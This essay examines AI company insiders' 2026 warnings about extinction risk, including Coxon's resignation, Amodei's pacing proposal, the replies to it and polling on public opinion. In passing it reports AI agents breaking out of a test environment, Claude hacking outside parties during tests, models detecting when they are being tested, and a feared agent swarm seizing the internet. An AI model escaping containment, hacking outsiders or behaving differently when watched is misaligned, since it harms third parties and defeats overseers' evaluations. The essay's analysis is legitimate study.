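On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers try "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. AI researchers had exchanged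 estimates of extinction risk for years, but most people hadn't known this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic when millions found out.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thinks neither company's safety work can withstand the pressure of competition, though he didn't call the work fake. He also thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. So when he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", he was judging the race between them, not reporting a particular lapse. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

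Coxon gave evidence about what AI company staff believe. For example, he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". But he published no measurement or document that would help anyone judge whether those colleagues are right. He did say that models now detect when someone is testing them, but Bengio and colleagues had already reported this problem in February.

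Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. His estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction got most of the attention, but he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to produce one. The statement about the plan is more informative, because Hubinger can't know the probability of extinction but is very well placed to know whether his company has a plan. In a follow-up he said that current models pose a low risk. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better versions of themselves.

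In a five-point post, Samuel Marks, who works on safety research at Anthropic, described the plan, to the extent there is one, as making AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That would be important if true, but Marks gave no figures. A company could check it with an anonymous staff poll. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, seniority made little difference. Even if he is right about AI companies, senior people may worry more because they know more, or because people who were already worried founded some of these companies.

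Anthropic declined to comment on the posts when International Business Times asked. *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews, quotes a statement in which the company said it had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks as well as its benefits. In August, Anthropic had published an assessment that rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low, but the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research. Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict the assessment, because it concerned systems that don't exist yet, but someone who read only the assessment would be much less worried than someone who read only his post.

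### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive started a conversation of his own with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the July break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could do catastrophic damage.

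Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to deceive anyone. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, so he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

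1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei published the essay on his personal website, but he used it to commit Anthropic to the first step, so readers can fairly treat it as a company statement. He supported his claim about acceleration with links to Anthropic and OpenAI publications. His forecast that a swarm of agents might be able to seize the internet within 6–12 months is much harder to assess, and he called it a worry. The commitment on evaluators could matter more than the claim or the forecast, because evaluators might produce evidence that outsiders have never had.

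According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He had been moving in this direction since the break-in. Axios reported in July that he thought companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. A day after endorsing Amodei's essay, he added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI. These replies show that rivals might accept common limits, but they contain no new evidence about the danger.

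President Trump rejected the proposal, called its premise a "sick conspiracy", and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He worried mainly that it would give China an advantage. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Neither Trump nor the newspaper addressed in their replies whether a more capable swarm could do what Amodei fears. The Pentagon also rejected the extinction warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

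Security specialists engaged more closely with the incidents. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports their view that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. They are qualified to judge how agents got out of a test environment and how to prevent it happening again. But Amodei and Coxon mostly fear systems that don't exist yet, and experience with today's break-ins can't settle whether familiar methods would contain those systems.

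### Reasons to speak

The best reason for developers to speak is that they have evidence nobody else has. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The British government's knowledge of a new model can therefore depend on whether the company chooses to share it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the early signs of acceleration that the company reported in August.

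AI developers have a stronger case for publishing evidence than for publishing opinions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but says it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. Heeding them is reasonable as a short-term rule but unsatisfactory in a democracy, because the public would have to take the companies' word for things the companies could show them.

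People who bear a risk also have a claim to know about it, even if it is small or uncertain. In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the United States passed a law requiring companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store. People who live near a plant can find out what is in its tanks without having to prove that a leak is likely. Everyone bears the risk from AI, and most people never agreed to it. Coxon made a version of this argument when he wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat).

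The public's claim to know about AI risks doesn't extend to methods that would help someone build a weapon. The unilateralist's curse applies to these methods, because if many people can each publish one, whoever most underestimates the harm is likely to publish it. An employee's fear about AI is also harder to verify than a chemical inventory, which neighbours can check against the tanks.

Saying nothing would also affect what people believe. AI companies constantly tell the public what their models can do, so if they don't mention danger, people may reasonably infer that they haven't seen any. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, the public has been getting a reassuring version of what the best-informed people think. His claim needs some qualification, though, because several leading executives have warned the public, even if some sound more frightened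 in private. The heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Dnews reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going very badly.

### Commercial interest

Many people suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their staff spoke out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the posts but thought some of the messaging might be "PR and marketing".

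A speaker's motive for making a claim affects how much we learn from hearing it, but doesn't make the claim false. Suppose you put the chance of a serious danger at 10%. A disinterested expert would warn you 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise your estimate to 40%. A company that gains from sounding powerful might warn you 60% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise your estimate to only about 12%. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger. If the company publishes a test that others can repeat, the result is just as good whatever the company's motives were.

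Readers can also consider whether a statement serves the speaker's interest. Saying that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous might attract investors, but saying that the company has no plan to control the next version is unlikely to, so that part of Hubinger's post is harder to explain as marketing. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he gave up others that would have vested two months later, which is good evidence that he is sincere. Sincere insiders can still be wrong. The writer Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement.

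Readers can also check a company's statements against its other conduct. The critic Nathan Calvin listed decisions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's talk of caution. One was abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Another was a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests. Anthropic later backed away from that description. Amodei replied to Calvin in October with a list of choices that cost the company money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, goes through both lists.

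The letter to Congress is the most troubling item on either list. Amodei's essay cited incidents at Anthropic as a reason to take the break-in at Hugging Face seriously, but the company had told legislators that its own incidents did not show misaligned goals. Anyone deciding how far to trust a company should compare what it tells the public, legislators and investors.

Investors at least have some legal protection. Nolan notes that both companies must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus they publish before selling shares. Investors can sue over important omissions, so companies have good reason to include the dangers they know about. But lawyers respond by listing every risk they can think of, which makes it hard to tell which ones the company takes seriously.

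### Who sets the terms

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but objects to letting him set the terms. He argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, because governments would make its rivals adopt testing the company already does. He also thinks Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf's most specific criticism is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that misleads them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they won't be independent if Anthropic's investors fund them generously, and that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much as the staff around them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen,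 the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

Amodei has partly anticipated this. He calls on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and he admits that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (highlighted by Ball, 2026, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). But requiring companies to admit evaluators isn't enough if the companies choose and pay them. Karpf's objection is a good reason for a regulator to appoint the evaluators, but not for Amodei to have kept quiet.

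A harder problem is that developers who start the conversation can set its agenda. Amodei asks how fast the leading companies should build AI. Coxon asks whether private companies should be making this decision at all, and has suggested a temporary ban on improving models. Lina Khan argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to chair, could do more to hold companies liable for harm. If Amodei's question comes first, Coxon's and Khan's points look like side issues, even though legislators might have preferred to begin with them.

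Silence wouldn't remove this influence, because companies also affect what people talk about whenever they launch a product. It would be better for them to join public conversations more often than they start them, by publishing evidence, answering legislators' questions, and leaving others to decide which policies to debate. But they should volunteer evidence that nobody outside the company could know to ask for, such as a result from an unreleased model. By this standard, Anthropic was right to raise the signs of acceleration without being asked. The case for Amodei to publish a three-step plan is weaker, since other people are just as able to design policies.

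### Present harms and false agreement

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from scams, disinformation, lost jobs and lost privacy, as Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* notes. An additional worry about developers is that talking about a future superintelligence lets them avoid discussing complaints about the products they sell today. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people often raise concerns about AI in public but rarely focus on existential threats.

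Developers can avoid some of this conflict by fully reporting incidents that matter to both groups. For example, an AI agent that hacks a company that had nothing to do with a test causes harm now and also provides evidence about loss of control. Both groups would also benefit from full reports of fraud and other misuse of developers' models. Critics are right to be suspicious of a developer that warns about extinction but won't release data on present harms.

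Warnings from insiders can also make the science look settled. Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, and Marks about what "AI developers" believe, as though developers all agreed. But only about 4% of employees at three of the leading companies signed the July letter on pacing, and the signatories disagreed with one another. Journalists can add to the impression. Nolan called Hubinger's estimate close to a 10% figure from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but the survey question had no deadline and covered more than extinction.

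Repetition makes this worse. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it, whatever the evidence. More than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post drew about sixteen times as much attention, although the evidence for Coxon's view isn't sixteen times as strong.

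Cascades are a reason to tell people about the disagreement in the same post as the warning, because few people who see the warning will read a correction later. They don't justify silence, since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

### What employees are free to say

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI risk. Many employees can't afford to do that. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the policy.

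The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

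- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- Companies would let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not punish staff who released confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

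Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and bars them from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But it mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it, and it wasn't written to protect someone who posts a warning on X instead of taking it to an official. Nobody has fully met the request about confidential information. It is the hardest to grant because companies also have legitimate secrets, some of which would be dangerous if the wrong people got them.

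Changes in company practice are harder to confirm. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic also used concealed clauses against criticism in its severance agreements and backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. But Hubinger and Marks both agreed with much of Coxon's warning under their own names while still working at Anthropic, which OpenAI's current employees hadn't felt able to do in 2024.

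Employees can have a financial reason to stay quiet even when no contract clause requires it. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before their shares vest. Someone whose shares may soon be worth millions has a reason not to upset investors, and whistleblower laws don't remove it.

AI safety researchers also disagree about whether they should speak publicly. In 2025, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that researchers who join AI companies to make AI safer, but would prefer a ban on building superhuman AI, should say so publicly. If they keep quiet, politicians may assume that the people closest to the technology are content with the race to build it. Researchers can keep working while saying that they would stop if everyone else did.

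The main argument against speaking publicly is that researchers who do so may lose influence inside their companies, where they might otherwise persuade a manager to delay a dangerous release. Their technical results may also look partisan once they have campaigned for a policy. And they can't control how widely their statements spread. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and didn't expect his resignation letter to reach so many people.

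These are good reasons not to require every researcher to campaign, but weaker reasons to hide an estimate of the risk. If employees can speak only after resigning, the public will mostly hear from the press office and from those who were worried enough to resign, and neither is a good guide to what the rest of the staff think. A researcher can give her own estimate without endorsing a ban, and colleagues who disagree should be equally free to give theirs.

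### Conditions for responsible speech

Most of the objections above are about how developers speak, and developers could address nearly all of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks for discussion that is "sober, fact-based" and acknowledges uncertainty, and says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks Amodei concedes too much by suggesting that the risks may not materialise even if AI advances quickly. Leaving out likelihood also means readers can't tell whether Amodei has a 1% risk in mind or a 50% one.

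A fuller set of conditions follows from the problems with the 2026 statements:

- Speakers should separate their own views from their company's. Otherwise people may mistake a personal guess for an official finding, or a press release for what the staff believe.
- They should define the event and the period, and say what they assume about regulation. Without these, nobody can compare two estimates.
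- They should describe the range of expert opinion, so that listeners don't take a few colleagues for a whole field.
- They should declare their interests, including shares in their own company or a rival, because listeners can't allow for an interest they don't know about.
- They should publish their evidence, or let an independent body examine it if publication would be dangerous.
- They should say what would change their minds. Someone who can't think of anything that would lower their estimate is not treating it as a claim about the world.

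The last condition is the one people most often neglect, although Rosenberg's forecasters showed that even people who disagree completely can meet it.

A company should meet a higher standard than an employee writing a short post. It has the data, the staff and the time to check its wording, and its statements can affect markets and laws. It should be especially careful when it starts the conversation, because nobody else has yet had a chance to add what it leaves out.

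### Two posts compared

Hubinger and Marks wrote on the same subject, for the same company and in reply to the same thread. Here is how Hubinger's first post and Marks's five points measure up:

| Condition | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or company view | Partly: "I personally" for the estimate, but "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone | Yes, in the first line, though he goes on to describe what "AI developers" believe |
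| Event and period | Mostly: all humans die within ten years, over 10%; no assumption about regulation | Partly: "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within "the next few years"; no probability |
| Range of expert opinion | No | No, only that senior staff worry more |
| Interests | Mentions his employer but no financial stake | Names his employer and says that he signed the July letter; no financial stake |
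| Evidence | None for the estimate; first-hand knowledge that there is no plan | Break-ins that readers can look up; none for the claim about senior staff |
| What would change his mind | No | No |

Hubinger gives the clearer definition, so his estimate can be compared with other people's, as long as journalists don't change the deadline. Marks does better on his own position and on evidence, and he explains why companies carry on despite the risk. But his phrase "similarly bad outcomes" could cover very different futures, and by writing "could" he commits to almost nothing about how likely they are.

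Neither mentions that many AI researchers would disagree. This is the most serious omission, because so many people were learning about the subject for the first time. Hubinger's "we" may be accurate for his colleagues, but a reader new to the subject could easily take it to mean everyone who understands AI.

It would be unfair to expect a survey of the literature in a post on X. But a researcher with the same views could meet most of the conditions in a few sentences, for example:

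> Speaking for myself, I put the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at about 10% if governments pass no new rules. Many AI researchers would put it far lower, and some would put it higher. I work for an AI company and own shares in it. Some test results worry me. I would halve my estimate if independent evaluators found that unintended behaviour kept getting rarer as models improved, including when the models couldn't tell they were being tested.

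This would probably get fewer than 100 million views, but readers would learn what the researcher fears, that other experts disagree, and which future results to look for.

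## How the public responds to warnings from divided experts

A post like that one might inform readers, or it might only make them trust its writer less. Polls show how worried people already are, but testing how a particular wording affects them requires an experiment. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change or official statistics, and only a few are about AI.

### Where opinion stood before September 2026

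In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20% answered "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", for a total of 53% after rounding. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the true figure could be just under half. The published results for this question show no "not sure" answers, although many other questions allowed them, so people without an opinion apparently had to give a likelihood anyway.

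The answers are not very consistent. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% called both likely. Perhaps they only meant that each was possible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave only a 35% chance of a far smaller disaster by 2050, so many people who call the destruction of humanity "somewhat likely" probably don't think it is more likely than not.

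Pew Research Center (2025) compared the public's views of AI in general with those of experts. It surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts during 2024, according to eWeek. About half of the public (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Someone who hears mainly from frightened insiders could therefore misjudge how experts typically feel about AI. But Pew's comparison doesn't show which group thinks extinction is more likely, because an expert can be excited about AI and still put that risk at 10%.

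People also tend to see AI as a bigger danger to society than to individuals. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% called it that risky for the average American.

### What changed after the warnings

Several pollsters asked about extinction soon after Anthropic's researchers spoke out. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune reported the result under the headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which is accurate only if a "moderate" risk counts. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the full breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published a poll in October, and The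 Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports it in detail.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
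| ABC News, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Either a third or nearly three-quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI, depending on which 2026 poll you quote. Much of that difference must come from wording. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can easily be "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but probably wouldn't call the risk high. Counting only the people in Politico's poll who chose "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37%, close to the 33% in ABC's.

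*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, claims that belief in the danger "rose on cue" after the warnings. It compares the 53% from 2025 with the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll, but the questions were different. Questions that pollsters repeated word for word are better evidence, and the answers to them changed little. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

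This may be because many people were already worried. They hadn't missed the news, since 69% in the Reuters poll said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Neither repeated question was about extinction, though, so fear of extinction could have risen without showing up in these results.

A longer YouGov series does ask about extinction. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By December 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, even though AI had become much more capable. It rose again in YouGov's polling during 2025. The recent increase is mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that their concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If concern about AI becomes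 a sign of which party someone supports, experts may find it harder to change people's minds with evidence.

Public opinion about what to do about AI also depends on which options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices, including slowing down, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

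People can evidently worry about AI without trusting AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and about the same share were concerned about human survival.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out their doubts because they expect that admitting them would make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some participants saw a plain figure, for example on unemployment or migration. Others saw the same figure with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly,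 and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

This suggests that "between 2% and 8%" is better than "about 5%, though nobody can be sure". But AI researchers, unlike official statisticians, have no generally accepted method for calculating such a range, and this may affect public trust. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) found that Americans trusted a forecast of sea-level rise more when scientists added a best and a worst case. The benefit disappeared when the scientists also said that storm surges made the full effect impossible to predict. Warnings about AI are more like the forecast with the storm-surge caveat, since people can always point to something the forecaster hasn't thought of.

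Conflict between experts is a different problem from uncertainty within one estimate. Two researchers might both say that the risk is between 1% and 20%, or one might say 1% and the other 20%. An outsider learns about the same range in both cases. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson compared pairs of messages like these on subjects other than AI. People preferred vague experts who agreed to precise experts who disagreed, and found the disagreeing experts less credible.

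Later research mostly supports the distinction. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists usually had negative ones. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policies.

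The work of van der Bles and colleagues does not prove that AI experts can discuss their disagreements without losing public trust. But if people trust a field less after learning that its experts disagree, their earlier trust may have been too high. Measuring trust alone doesn't show whether people's views have become more accurate.

### Messages about consensus

Climate communicators have the opposite task of telling people that experts agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points. The team argued that this higher estimate leads people to accept climate change, worry about it and finally support action.

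The psychologist Dan Kahan disputed this in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He reanalysed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original team replied that the message works indirectly, through several small steps, and in 2019 reported supporting results from a new sample of 6,301 people.

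A larger study by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, helps explain how both sides could find support. It tested the message on 10,527 people and measured its effect with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The message corrected people's estimates of the agreement among scientists (d = 0.47). Its effect on belief in climate change was much smaller (d = 0.06 to 0.10), and it did not directly increase support for public action. A d of 0.47 means that about 68% of those who saw the message would score above the control group's average, and a d of 0.06 means that about 52% would, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

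Telling people how much climate scientists agree works because people underestimate that agreement. Nobody can honestly use the same method to warn about extinction from AI, because AI researchers have no comparable agreement about that risk.

Organisations could report expert agreement on narrower points, provided they don't imply that it extends to extinction. The specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI have a high responsibility to deal with its risks, and experts agree that criminals use AI for fraud. The climate experiments suggest that people would learn what experts think from such messages but not change their own views much.

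### False balance and its opposite

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favors one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural.

Giving people the correct numbers doesn't always prevent them from misjudging how much experts agree. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse at telling the claims most economists accepted from the ones that divided them, even though they could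 see the counts. Reading a comment from each side apparently made the sides look more equal.

A journalist who gave equal space to someone denying that AI-assisted fraud exists would create false balance. Quoting both a worried researcher and a sceptic about extinction from AI is fair, because researchers disagree about it, but it can still mislead. If Christiano and LeCun each get three paragraphs, readers may think that every researcher is either very alarmed or not worried "at all", when many give probabilities such as 2%, 5% or 10%.

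The opposite mistake is to present one camp as the whole field. This is easy to do without saying anything false. A reporter can interview five people who work on AI safety, quote them accurately and write that "experts fear" extinction. Another can interview five professors who build ordinary machine-learning tools and write that experts dismiss the risk. Koehler's result suggests that ending either article with a survey figure might not be enough to undo the impression. Quoting someone from the middle of the range would probably help more, though he didn't test that.

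### Present harms and extinction

Many critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

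The polls from autumn 2026 fit this result, even though by then people had seen weeks of coverage rather than a few headlines. In ABC's poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase inequality, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

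This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. It doesn't fully resolve the concerns of critics such as Margaret Mitchell, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. An extinction warning could displace a hearing on discrimination even if no voter became less concerned about it. Researchers would have to track news coverage, hearings and budgets before and after a wave of warnings to find out whether this happens.

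### The Harvard event

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could answer an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 people whose before and after responses could be matched.

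The main question was AI Impacts' general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven bands.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each band | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
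| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. The median rose by a whole band, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have benefited more from the counterarguments, but they accept that two people are very weak evidence. Still, the pattern resembles the result of Field's experiment, in which machine-learning researchers hardly changed their views after reading a short warning.

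The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so it was far from typical of the public. Its median estimate before the talk was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the "unimpeded" assumption may explain part of the gap. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting among worried people or of answering the same question twice. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to answer the second. Both authors were on stage, one of them as the advocate. There is no report of a follow-up survey weeks later, so the change may not have lasted.

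Kestin and Soares say the rise in confidence suggests that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not he is right, and confidence rose most among newcomers, on a question where experts remain far apart. A better study would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic such as Thorstad, both of them, or a talk on something else. It would then ask for their own opinion and test whether they could describe the range of expert opinion.

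### Wording a warning

These experiments give some guidance to anyone who reports expert opinion on AI risk, although most of it comes from other subjects. Here are three ways to report AI Impacts' 2024 survey:

| Wording | What readers are likely to take from it |
|---|---|
| "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10%." | That researchers share an estimate |
| "Experts are bitterly divided over whether AI will kill us all." | That there are two opposed camps and nobody knows anything |
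| "About half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power. The other half gave less, and about a quarter gave 25% or more." | That estimates vary widely, and roughly how |

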